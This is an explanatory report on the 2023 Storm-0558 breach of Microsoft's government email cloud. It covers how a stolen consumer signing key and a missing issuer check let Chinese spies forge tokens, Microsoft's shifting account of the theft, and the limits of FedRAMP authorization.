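# The 2023 Storm-0558 breach of Microsoft's government email cloud and the limits of FedRAMP authorization

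## The breach in brief, and how tokens and cloud authorization work

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior United States officials in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group had a secret key belonging to Microsoft's login system and could use it to forge credentials that passed as real, so it did not need the officials' passwords. When a federal inquiry ended in March 2024, Microsoft still could not explain how the group had obtained the key. The State Department, an Exchange Online customer, noticed the intrusion in mid-June and alerted Microsoft, which blocked the group's access before the end of the month. The government version of the service had been through a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which federal agencies use to vet commercial clouds before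 storing data in them.

### Who lost email, and how much

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest public count of the victims. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The personal accounts were individual Microsoft accounts, some of them Hotmail addresses, whose owners probably had ties to the same organizations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs; and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. Outside the United States, the victims included several British organizations, and the Board also counted four foreign government bodies, three companies and four educational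 institutions. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) had earlier put the total at about 25 organizations.

The State Department found that thirteen of its accounts had been compromised and about 60,000 emails stolen. All the emails were unclassified, and the department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said that "classified systems were not hacked", according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). Unclassified mail can still be very useful to a rival foreign ministry. The department's victims worked mostly on Indo-Pacific diplomacy, according to a Senate staff briefing described in TechRadar's *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 US government emails in Microsoft breach*, and the intruders also took a list of all the department's email accounts. Some of the first mailboxes the department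 found compromised belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. The Board treats the timing as only a partial clue to the motive.

Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that access might have begun earlier, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days. The board also found that the group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Microsoft believes the intruders limited their access, weighing what they wanted to read against the risk of detection. If so, the 22 organizations and 503 accounts reflect the group's priorities much more than the access it had.

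### The Board and its brief

The Cyber Safety Review Board, created by a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, was a panel of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. Its first two reviews covered Log4j, a flaw in widely used logging software, and Lapsus$, an extortion gang. On 11 August 2023, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas assigned it to review the Microsoft breach and, more broadly, how cloud companies verify their users' identities. MeriTalk's *Cyber Safety Review Board to Look Into Microsoft Hack* quotes him as saying that organizations of every kind now depend on the cloud, so it is "imperative that we understand the vulnerabilities of that technology".

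Twelve Board members took part, eight from federal agencies and four from outside government. They spoke with 20 organizations, including Microsoft, three of its competitors (Google, Amazon and Oracle), two of the victim departments, and FedRAMP. The organizations participated voluntarily, and the Board credits Microsoft with full cooperation.

Many of this source's footnotes read only "Anonymized" or "Board Meeting", so outside readers cannot check much of what they support. One of the panel's twelve members also represented the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that founded FedRAMP, so the panel was not fully independent of the program it was judging. However, nobody else has published an account based on comparable access to Microsoft and the victims, and most later writing on the breach relies on this one.

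### Storm-0558

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group has been active since about 2000. Microsoft has mostly seen it target diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies in the United States and Europe, and people connected with Taiwan or with the Uyghurs, the mainly Muslim minority of China's far west. It has also targeted media companies, think tanks and telecommunications firms. It usually seeks access to email, through phishing, stolen passwords or flaws in internet-facing servers. Microsoft had also seen it experiment with stealing and reusing login tokens since at least August 2021. Microsoft renamed the group Antique Typhoon in August 2024.

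Microsoft states with "moderate confidence" that Storm-0558 is based in China and with "high confidence" that it is distinct from other Chinese groups it resembles. Part of the published evidence is a chart showing that the group worked from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday, though those hours alone would fit anyone in the same time zone. The Board, which had access to US intelligence agencies, went further and described the group as affiliated with the People's Republic of China. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps to defend federal networks, judged the campaign consistent with the work of a skilled state actor, and there is no serious rival account.

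The evidence for the group's older history is weaker, but the Board connects Storm-0558 with two earlier intrusions. In Operation Aurora, in 2009, attackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. They looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the cryptographic keys behind login cookies. In 2011, attackers broke into the security company RSA and stole the secret keys behind SecurID, a system of small devices that displayed one-time login codes for tens of millions of users. Both intrusions closely resemble the 2023 breach because the attackers went after the secrets that make credentials valid rather than individual users' passwords.

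The resemblance may be why the Board's wording becomes more certain as the report goes on. In the summary, "industry" links Storm-0558 to both operations. In the body, Google's threat analysts could link "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and the RSA theft, and the footnote for the RSA part gives an anonymized source. In the findings, the Board treats earlier attempts "by the threat actor" as settled fact. The connected entity could be a shared person, contractor or server, and the Board does not specify which. Some continuity between the groups seems likely, but it is unproven that they are the same group. The Board's criticism of Microsoft does not depend much on whether they are, because every large cloud company knew after 2009 that someone was trying to get keys of this kind.

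### What a signing key does

When a diplomat opens her mail in a web browser, the mail service sends the browser to an identity system, the part of the cloud that logs people in. The identity system checks her password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from her phone. If they are correct, it creates a token, a short digital statement of who she is, which identity system issued it, which service it is for and when it expires. The identity system signs the token with a secret number, the private signing key, and the browser passes the signed token to the mail service. The mail service checks the signature with a second number, the public key, which anyone can see. It should also check the issuer, the intended service and the expiry date. If everything is valid, it opens the mailbox.

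The arithmetic behind the signature makes the two keys unequal. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme named after the same inventors as the company, the signer first reduces the token to a number *h*, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The signer then computes

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *n* is a very large number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The service receives *s* along with the token. It knows *n* and a public exponent *e*, computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, and accepts the signature if the result is *h* again. (Real systems also pad *h* before signing it.) Whoever creates the pair of keys picks *e* and *d* so that one operation undoes the other. To get from *e* and *n* back to *d*, an outsider would have to split *n* into its prime factors, which nobody can do at the sizes in use. So anyone can check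 a signature, but only a holder of *d* can produce one.

A valid signature therefore proves only that somebody had the private key, not that a login took place. A thief with the key can write a token that names the ambassador, sign it and present it to the mail service, and the signature will pass the check. Microsoft calls this token forgery. The thief skips the login page, so a longer password or a better second factor would not slow him down. A service could guard against forgery by checking each token against a register of tokens actually issued, but Microsoft's did not work that way, and in the Board's words it "accepted a token that it had not issued".

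A stolen signing key is much more dangerous than a stolen password or token. A stolen password opens one account, and a second factor may still block the thief. A stolen token gets past the second factor, because the user has already supplied it, but it works for only one user and it expires. With a stolen signing key, the thief can make new tokens for any user the key covers, for as long as services accept its signatures. Victims can't shut the thief out by changing their passwords, because the thief doesn't need them. Only the operator of the identity system can do that, by withdrawing the key so that services stop accepting its signatures. Congressman Bacon received an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent and changed the password by another route. The FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong and that the fault lay in a compromise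 affecting Microsoft.

Microsoft ran two identity systems with separate signing keys, one for consumers and one for enterprise customers, including government agencies. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system. It should not have worked for government mailboxes, but a second fault, in how Exchange Online checked tokens, allowed it to.

### How FedRAMP authorizes a cloud service

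An agency that moves its email into a company's data centers can no longer inspect the machines itself. Agencies used to vet each cloud service separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently, according to an investigation of FedRAMP by the news organization ProPublica. In 2011 the Obama administration instructed agencies to use cloud services wherever a secure, reliable and affordable one existed, and that December the Office of Management and Budget set up FedRAMP to standardize the vetting. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. Its principle was "do once, use many times," meaning that a service would get one thorough assessment that every other agency could reuse.

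The process starts by assessing how much harm a failure would do. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* sorts services into three impact levels according to the harm that would result from a loss of confidentiality (someone unauthorized reads the data), integrity (someone unauthorized alters it) or availability (nobody can get at it). Low means limited harm to an agency's operations, assets or people, Moderate means serious harm, and High means harm that could be severe or catastrophic.

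The impact level determines the control baseline, the list of security requirements that the service must meet. FedRAMP draws these from SP 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. A control is a fairly general instruction. AU-2, for example, covers which events a system must be able to log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained* gives 156 controls for Low and 323 for Moderate, and the High list is longer. These counts are from the fifth revision of the baselines, which FedRAMP released on 30 May 2023, two weeks after Storm-0558's first known access. Services that agencies were already using that spring had been assessed under an earlier revision.

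A cloud service depends on other services for storage, networking and logins, so someone has to decide which parts an assessment will cover. FedRAMP calls the line around those parts the authorization boundary. It doesn't have to match the product that a customer buys. Microsoft, for instance, sells one of its government offerings as a single bundle but splits it into two sets of authorizations, one for the Office 365 applications and one for Azure, its general cloud platform. An agency with one subscription therefore relies on two separate assessments.

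The provider then writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control inside the boundary. A third-party assessor, an accredited private firm, draws up a test plan, carries out the tests and reports the results. The provider lists the remaining weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. These documents make up the assessment package. The provider chooses and pays the assessor, which the GSA told ProPublica creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. The assessor still has a clear incentive to please the provider, and this matters because much of what the government knows about the inside of a commercial cloud comes from this package.

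An agency that wants the service reads the package and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an authorization. FedRAMP's staff also review the package, and the service appears on the public FedRAMP Marketplace, where other agencies can find it and build on the first agency's work. Afterwards the provider has to keep showing that the controls hold, through regular vulnerability scans, progress reports on known weaknesses and a fresh assessment each year. In this process, called continuous monitoring, officials review the evidence the provider sends, but nobody from the government watches the provider's network for intruders.

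The government has given different accounts of who decides whether a cloud service is safe. A 2024 White House memorandum called for FedRAMP to be "an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. The GSA later told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to ensure agencies have enough information to weigh the risk themselves, not to decide whether a service is safe enough to use. The GSA's description fits the formal process, in which the agency accepts the risk. But ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review and rely on another agency's authorization. The whole series of authorizations can then depend on what the provider wrote and what its paid assessor tested.

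### GCC and GCC High

Exchange Online has three versions for American government customers. GCC, the Government Community Cloud, serves federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and some contractors. It is built on Microsoft's commercial service. Microsoft keeps government content in the United States, limits access to screened staff and, according to its *Office 365 Government*, separates the content "logically" from that of commercial customers. This means that software separates the content, which may be on the same machines. GCC High is a separate environment that is more isolated from the commercial cloud. Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC High and DoD* presents it as a product for contractors that hold sensitive defense information or export-controlled data. The Defense Department has its own environment.

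ProPublica reports that Storm-0558 got into GCC. The Board does not name the environment, but Microsoft wrote in July 2023 that the affected accounts were "in the public cloud" and that no other environment was affected, which fits GCC and would rule out GCC High. FedRAMP had authorized GCC before the breach, though Microsoft lists the level as Moderate on some pages and High on others. FedRAMP did not authorize GCC High until 26 December 2024, a year and a half after the breach, although the Justice Department had approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department.

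## How the signing key was managed and stolen

The key that Storm-0558 used in 2023 was seven years old, and Microsoft had planned to retire it two years earlier. Outsiders could work out its dates because an identity system has to publish its public keys. Services that check tokens download these keys from an open list, and each key has a certificate with an issue date and an expiry date. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2023, compared copies of Microsoft's list from before and after the breach. Microsoft had replaced one key between 27 June and 5 July, and the thumbprint of its certificate (a short identifying code) matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The certificate was issued on 5 April 2016 and expired on 4 April 2021.

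Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, the month before its certificate expired. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, unforeseen problems in hardening the consumer key systems delayed the removal. Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether that year, and the 2016 key was still valid when the State Department reported the intrusion in June 2023.

### Rotation by hand

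Operators replace signing keys at intervals, a practice called rotation, so that a stolen key is useful only for a limited time. The operator creates a new pair of keys, adds the new public key to the list and waits for services to download it. The identity system then starts signing with the new private key. Once the last tokens signed with the old key have expired, the operator takes the old public key off the list. This last step protects users from a stolen key, but if the operator does it too early, services refuse tokens that people still hold and lock them out of their mail.

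Microsoft's consumer identity system, designed more than twenty years ago, had no automatic way to rotate or deactivate keys. Staff did this by hand, and infrequently. Microsoft later automated key rotation in its enterprise identity system and intended to move the consumer system to the same technology, but it had not done so by the time of the breach. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys entirely. It also had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys still in use.

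Automated key management could also fail. Microsoft gave an example in a preliminary report on an outage of Azure Active Directory, its enterprise identity system, now called Entra. The system's software removes unused keys on a schedule. Microsoft had marked one key "retain" to keep it through a complicated migration between clouds, but a bug made the software ignore the mark and remove the key. Applications then stopped trusting tokens signed with it. The Board does not name the outage that ended manual rotation, and it blames the manual process, so this may well have been a different event. Either outage would make an engineer reluctant to withdraw a key, because customers notice immediately if a key is removed too early, while an old key left on the list does no visible harm until somebody steals it.

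In July 2023 Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive". This was true in that its identity system no longer signed tokens with the key, but services still accepted the key's signatures. In *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) thought the acceptance of an expired key pointed to a fault in key validation.

The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished automating rotation, or built an alert for aging keys. The first two claims are hard to dispute, but an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and Microsoft had already missed one retirement date for this key. The Board suggests rotating keys monthly, for example, and Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*, a second analysis from September 2023, recommends every few weeks. On a monthly schedule, Microsoft would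 have used more than eighty keys between April 2016 and June 2023.

Schneier also complained that the key should have stayed in a hardware security module, a device that signs data internally and is built not to release the private key. An intruder who takes over a server connected to such a module can request signatures but cannot copy the key. Wiz gives cloud customers the same advice, though it concedes that Microsoft's scale may have made this impossible. The Board also accepts that traditional modules may not be viable at some scales, but it still wants providers to isolate their keys and release as little key material as possible. Microsoft kept its enterprise keys in a hardened store and moved the consumer keys there only after the breach.

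Microsoft says it finished replacing the 2016 key on 29 June 2023 and revoked every other consumer key that was valid at the time of the incident on the same day. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June but discovered that the group was using it on about 26 June, so Microsoft's date seems more likely.

### The 2021 break-in through Affirmed Networks

Before the 2023 breach, Storm-0558 had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through Affirmed Networks, a 5G and advanced networking company whose purchase Microsoft announced on 26 March 2020 and completed on 23 April. Microsoft believes that the group had targeted an Affirmed engineer for their experience in those fields and compromised the engineer's device before the sale. If so, the group was probably after telecommunications technology and gained its route into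 Microsoft by chance.

After the sale, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked from the compromised device, so the intruders could capture a login token. A Microsoft spokesperson said they had used token-stealing malware, according to TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*. The group then replayed the token, presenting the captured copy as its own, and entered Microsoft's network as the engineer. Because the token was stolen rather than forged, it gave the group only that one employee's access.

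Microsoft told the Board that when it buys a company, it installs monitoring tools to look for an existing compromise, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that its internal auditors may examine the company after the sale. But it failed to find that the engineer's laptop was compromised before letting the laptop connect to the corporate network.

Once inside, the group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Microsoft believes the group was looking for information about identity and how the company manages Azure services, and that it obtained sensitive authentication and identity data.

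Microsoft thinks Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion, in which the group read about the company's identity systems, is likely connected to its having one of the keys two years later. Microsoft told the Board it thinks so because the 2021 intrusion is the only other time it knows of that the group got into its network, which is weak evidence. It has no direct evidence linking the two intrusions, and nothing public places the key, or a file containing it, in the group's hands in 2021. A later summary by Wiz presents both intrusions as one sequence of events, which could lead readers to think the link is established. Microsoft also considers a malicious insider unlikely because its search found no evidence of one.

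### Forty-six hypotheses and a crash dump

On 26 June 2023 Microsoft discovered that the intruders had signed their tokens with the 2016 key. Its teams drew up 46 hypotheses for how the group had obtained it. Among the more extreme were that an insider had stolen the key as Microsoft created it, and that an adversary had a quantum computer powerful enough to break public-key cryptography. Such a computer could have calculated the private key from the public one, without any theft.

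Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis about the theft. The teams had to try to prove how it had happened, that nobody could repeat it in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect an attempt. Microsoft also looked for a breach of the signing system's perimeter and found no evidence of one. After re-examining the 2021 break-in, it began scanning its network for copies of the key and told the Board that this work was still going on.

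On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published its explanation of the theft, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. The account starts with a crash of the consumer signing system in April 2021. When a program crashes, the computer can save a snapshot of the program's memory, called a crash dump, to help engineers find the fault. Microsoft's software was supposed to strip secrets from the snapshot. According to the post, a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which two operations run) left the signing key in it, and Microsoft's systems did not detect the key.

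Believing that the dump held no key, Microsoft moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on its corporate network. Microsoft blocks email and web browsing on the production network because attackers often get in through them, but the corporate network allows both. A scan for stray credentials in the debugging environment also missed the key. Sometime after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft itself, because it had not kept them long enough, but it called this "the most probable mechanism" by which the key was stolen.

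Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, said Microsoft's post had "reset the bar" for transparency in incident reporting, a view that the technology news site The Stack described as common. TechTarget counted six security mistakes in the account. Admitting these mistakes may have made Microsoft's explanation look better supported than it was.

Wiz also praised Microsoft's openness but wrote that the post raised "as many questions as it answers". It asked whether the key had really leaked this way, when the group had taken over the engineer's account, and whether the same route could have exposed other keys. The Board later partly answered the timing question with its dates of April to August 2021. Microsoft declined to comment when TechTarget asked whether the group might have taken other sensitive information from the debugging environment.

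Microsoft could not confirm the central step in its account, because it had no crash dump containing the key and no logs showing that one had existed. According to the Board, Microsoft had only theorized that such a leak was technically feasible. Microsoft realized soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and it told the Board so in an interview in November 2023. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publication and eight days before the date on the Board's finished report. The Board later criticized the delay.

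### What the correction kept and withdrew

Microsoft placed the correction above the original post and left the old text underneath, so readers can compare the two.

| Point | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash dump | A dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| Race condition | It allowed the key to be in the dump | It affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment |
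| Moving the dump | Microsoft moved it, in line with its standard debugging process | The rules of the time did not prohibit this, so it could have happened; they prohibit it now |
| Scanning for credentials | It missed the key, a fault since corrected | It has limitations that Microsoft will address as it discovers them |
| Investigation | Concluded | Ongoing |

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that "operational errors" let key material leave the secure signing environment, and that Storm-0558 then accessed it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. This matches the September explanation, except that it no longer includes the crash dump. Microsoft also said that its description of the victims and the group's activity had not changed.

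In September, Microsoft used the race condition to explain how a key could have survived software designed to remove it. After the correction, the race condition explains only how a file could have left the secure signing environment, and Microsoft no longer offers a public explanation of how the key got into a file. The old text remains below the correction and still lists, among the improvements made since the breach, a fix for the race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps", which contradicts the correction.

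Microsoft also weakened its September claim that it had moved the crash dump. By March, it said only that its old rules would have allowed someone to move such a file. Most of the account now describes a way the theft could have happened and gives little evidence that it happened that way.

Microsoft also gave the Board and the public slightly different accounts. The Board reports that Microsoft came to see the crash-dump theory as no more probable than the others, but in its public correction, Microsoft still calls a broader version of that theory the leading hypothesis. The statements are compatible if the key left in some other kind of file, but customers who read only the correction could easily think the investigation was closer to an answer than it was.

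The leading hypothesis is still the most plausible of the routes Microsoft has described. Storm-0558 was inside the corporate network in 2021, looking for information about identity, and Microsoft found no sign of a malicious insider or a breach of the signing system. But the case rests largely on ruling out other routes, which Microsoft could do only if its records would have shown someone using them. Microsoft did not have the logs or other forensic data to establish how or when the key was stolen.

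### Why an unknown route is worse

If Microsoft had found the dump, its engineers could have limited the damage. They could have listed and replaced every secret in the snapshot, checked for other dumps from the same system, closed the path between the two networks and tested that it was closed.

The Board calls the loss of a key through unknown means "far more significant" because the victim cannot tell how the intruders got in or whether it has closed the openings they used. Microsoft had asked its teams to prove how the theft happened and that it could not happen again in the same way. Unless the teams can prove how it happened, they can rule out a repeat only through the routes they thought of.

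The date of the theft is also unknown. Wiz calculated that, if the crash-dump account is right, the group could have had the key since about May 2021, two years before the State Department noticed the intrusion. During that time it could have forged tokens for consumer accounts and for any application that failed to check tokens properly, as Exchange Online later did. Microsoft told the Board that it was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group, that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online. Wiz questioned whether Microsoft's logs went back far enough and were detailed enough to rule out forged tokens for other services. If the crash-dump account is wrong, the theft could have happened at almost any time after April 2016.

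The Board also left open the possibility that the group took other keys and sensitive data. Microsoft had addressed this concern in July 2023, saying that it had revoked all the consumer keys valid at the time and issued new ones from systems it had hardened since 2016. It believed the hardening blocked the ways the group could have taken a key. After the stolen key stopped working, the group turned to other techniques, including phishing, which suggested to Microsoft that the group had no other key to use.

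Revoking the keys is the strongest part of this reply, because it works however the thief got in. In September 2023, Wiz noticed that at least one key on Microsoft's current list had also been on the list in October 2022, and advised replacing it. This means Microsoft had not replaced every key it published, but it does not contradict Microsoft, because Wiz did not say whether the key was a consumer or an enterprise key. The point about hardening is weaker, since it assumes that Microsoft considered the route the thief actually used. The group's return to phishing is decent evidence but not proof, because a group with a second key might well save it for later after seeing Microsoft withdraw the first.

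Revoking a key also doesn't undo earlier theft, and investigators could learn what else the group took, or when, only from records. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. For the 2016 key, the effect of this rule would depend on what "expires" means. If the two years began on the expiry date in the certificate, Microsoft could have deleted the last of the logs in April 2023, two months before it learned of the theft. If they began when services stopped accepting the key, investigators would have had records covering all seven years.

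No later public finding appears to have settled how the group took the key. BTW Media, a small outlet that reviewed the case after the Board reported, still describes the route as unknown and warns that presenting the crash dump as the proven cause overstates the evidence. Microsoft has not made this clear to readers. Its July 2023 analysis, last modified in June 2025, still carries a September 2023 notice that the company "has completed a comprehensive technical investigation" into how the group acquired the key.

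## How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

The stolen key came from Microsoft's consumer identity system, so Exchange Online should have rejected government logins signed with it. It accepted them because of a mistake Microsoft made when it changed its mail systems in 2022.

### One list for both sets of keys

Each organization that uses the enterprise identity system has its own compartment, called a tenant, with a long identifying number. All personal accounts share one separate tenant. A token's issuer field contains the tenant's number, so a service can tell which organization the user comes from.

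Wiz explained in July 2023 that Microsoft publishes several lists of public keys for different types of application. Some lists contain only enterprise keys and some only consumer keys. A service that checks an enterprise-only list rejects a token signed with a consumer key because that key isn't on the list.

Customers wanted applications that accepted both work and personal accounts. To support this, Microsoft introduced a common endpoint in September 2018, a single web address that publishes the keys of both identity systems. Services that used it were no longer protected by separate key lists, so Microsoft had to rely on a rule instead.

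The rule is needed because OpenID Connect, the login standard that Microsoft follows, requires the issuer in a token to exactly match the issuer given with the service's key list. That comparison is enough when the list belongs to one tenant, but the common list serves every tenant, so it gives only a template with a blank for the tenant's number. Microsoft therefore publishes an issuer beside each key and tells developers to compare it with the issuer in the token. An enterprise key has the template beside it and can sign for any organization, while a consumer key has the consumer tenant's number and can sign only for that tenant.

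This check is Microsoft's extension to the standard, and each application's developer must make sure it runs. A developer who leaves it out may never notice, because genuine tokens pass with or without it.

Microsoft explained the requirement in its documentation, but the libraries of ready-made code it supplied to developers checked only that the signature was mathematically valid, not whether the key belonged to the right identity system. In 2022 Microsoft moved its mail systems to the common endpoint. According to Microsoft, the mail developers wrongly assumed that the libraries performed both checks, so they did not add the missing one.

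The Cyber Safety Review Board puts more of the blame on the libraries, which Microsoft had not adequately updated and which its partners also used. Wiz similarly argued in September 2023 that libraries should perform critical checks by default or warn developers who omit them. If Microsoft's own staff had misunderstood the documentation, its customers could easily do the same. Putting more of the blame on the libraries seems right, especially as Microsoft had about four years to update them between opening the common endpoint and moving its mail systems to it.

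If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key in March 2021, as planned, the key would have been gone before the mail systems started using the common list. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021, which would mean the group had it for months before this flaw made it useful against enterprise mail.

Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that the key worked on enterprise accounts. It told the Board that the group had been researching Microsoft's technology in test tenants and might have found out by trial and error. Wiz suggested that the group had read the library's open-source code, seen that the check was missing and guessed that some developers would forget to add it. Both explanations could be true, since someone who had spotted the gap in the code would still have had to find a vulnerable service.

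### A worked example

Suppose that Ana Reyes, an invented diplomat, works for Department X and keeps her mail in Exchange Online. A thief with the consumer key wants to read it. He writes a token with these fields:

| Field | Value in the forged token |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The enterprise identity system, tenant of Department X |
| User | Ana Reyes |
| Intended service | Exchange Online |
| Expiry | One hour from now |
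| Key identifier | C1 |

C1 is the consumer key. The other fields could all appear in a genuine token for Reyes. The thief can't put an enterprise key's identifier in the last field, because the mail service would then check his signature against that key and the check would fail.

The common list in this example has two entries. Key E1 may sign for any organization's tenant, and key C1 may sign only for the consumer tenant. The mail service now runs its checks:

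| Check | Correct validator | Flawed validator |
|---|---|---|
| Is C1 on the common list? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the signature match C1's public key? | Yes | Yes |
| **May C1 sign for the issuer in this token?** | **No, only for the consumer tenant** | **Check missing** |
| Is the token meant for Exchange Online? | Not reached | Yes |
| Is the token still within its expiry time? | Not reached | Yes |
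| Result | Refuses the token | Opens Reyes's mailbox |

The signature passes in both columns because the thief made it with C1's private key. The expiry check doesn't help much either, since the thief chooses the date. The missing check is the only one that distinguishes a consumer key from an enterprise key.

Exchange Online could make this check with public information. The archived common list that Wiz examined, from late June 2023, includes the stolen key with the consumer tenant as its issuer. Exchange Online only had to compare that entry with the token.

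The example simplifies the real system. Microsoft's published rules are for services that other developers build, and its own services may use different token formats. Microsoft's account of the flaw describes only the missing check, so the example assumes the other checks worked normally.

Even a correct validator would have accepted a token signed with the stolen key if it named a Hotmail user and the consumer tenant, because C1 was the right key for that tenant. Correct validation would therefore have protected the departments but not the 503 personal accounts. The Board concluded that without the validation error the intrusion would have been much narrower and would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.

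Microsoft's later guidance on replacing keys describes a design that makes this mistake harder to make. The validator reads the issuer first, then looks for the key on that issuer's own list, so developers have no separate check to forget. In the example, it would look for C1 among the keys for Department X, fail to find it and return an error. Microsoft recommends a separate list for each tenant even when an application serves many of them. Elsewhere in its documentation, Microsoft still describes the common list as more efficient for such applications, which is true but gives developers a reason to choose the riskier design.

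Microsoft could have found the flaw by signing a test token with a consumer key and trying it on an enterprise mailbox. Outsiders would have found this much harder. When CISA tried to recreate the intrusion, it could copy how the group downloaded mail but could not forge the token without the key. An outsider could have noticed that the library lacked the check, but would still have had to guess whether Exchange Online had added its own.

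Microsoft repaired the mail system with updated libraries. It added the check to its public development kit on 12 July 2023, the day after it first disclosed the breach, but other developers had to install the update to get the check in their applications. Microsoft's own services used various libraries to check tokens, which complicated the repair, according to the Board.

### How the group renewed its access

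Microsoft says its access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, although some kinds last about a day. When one expires, the user's application sends the identity system a separate credential, a refresh token, and receives a new access token without asking the user to log in again. Someone who copies only the access token loses access when it expires.

A second flaw let Storm-0558 get around this limit. Outlook on the web, the browser version of Outlook, obtained access tokens for Exchange Online through an interface called GetAccessTokenForResource. The group used its forged token to get through the normal login process, then requested an Exchange Online token from the interface and used that to retrieve mail.

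The interface should have accepted only tokens from one of Microsoft's two identity systems, but Microsoft found that it also accepted tokens the interface itself had issued. After the first forgery, the group could submit an access token it had received from the interface to get a new one, then use the new one to get another.

The renewal flaw did not give the group access to any additional mailboxes, because the group could have forged a new token whenever it needed one. Renewal was probably more convenient, and it may have attracted less attention because fewer forged tokens would have passed through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has not said that avoiding attention was the group's reason.

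The flaw also meant that Microsoft could not rely on withdrawing the key alone. Withdrawing a key stops a service from accepting new forgeries, but it does not necessarily cancel access tokens that the service has already issued in exchange for earlier ones. Microsoft dealt with the two problems in stages:

- On 26 June 2023, Outlook on the web stopped accepting the interface's own tokens for renewal.
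- On 27 June, Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in Outlook on the web, which ended the group's access to enterprise mail.
- On 29 June, it finished replacing the key.
- On 3 July, it blocked use of the key for all affected consumer customers, so that tokens issued earlier would stop working.

Microsoft also cleared stored login data from other systems to cancel any credentials derived from the stolen key. On 4 July, Storm-0558 shut down the last of the servers that Microsoft had seen it use to replay tokens.

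### Why passwords and second factors did not help

The tokens in this breach were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Exchange Online did not require proof that a token came from the user's own device or session.

Microsoft found that Storm-0558's scripts had access tokens and email data written directly into the code. The scripts could list a mailbox's folders, find conversations, and download messages and attachments. From 15 May, the group also ran dedicated servers for replaying tokens, with a web panel that had its own login page.

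Multi-factor login and password changes gave no protection because they secure the login, which an attacker with a forged token skips. The mail service receives neither the password nor the code from the user's phone, and it accepts the token as evidence that the user has already logged in.

Organizations can also make their users log in more often. In Microsoft's example, an organization requires a login every hour, but up to two and a half hours may pass between logins because token lifetimes vary. This limits a thief who has copied a genuine token and must go back to the identity system for another, but it wouldn't limit one who can forge tokens.

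Some providers tie each token to a particular session or request, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. This protects less well against forgery, because a thief with the signing key could tie a new token to their own machine.

### The dispute over how far the key could reach

Microsoft's first reports mentioned only Exchange Online and Outlook.com. On 21 July 2023, ten days after the first disclosure, Wiz argued that the key could have opened many other applications. Its reasoning followed from the published lists: any application that used a list containing the stolen key might accept tokens signed with it. Wiz found that the exposure depended on which accounts an application accepted:

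| Accounts the application accepted | Could the stolen key work? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes |
| Personal accounts and work accounts | Yes for personal accounts; for work accounts only if the application omitted the issuer check |
| Work accounts from any organization | Only if the developer had set it to use the common list |
| Work accounts from one organization | No |

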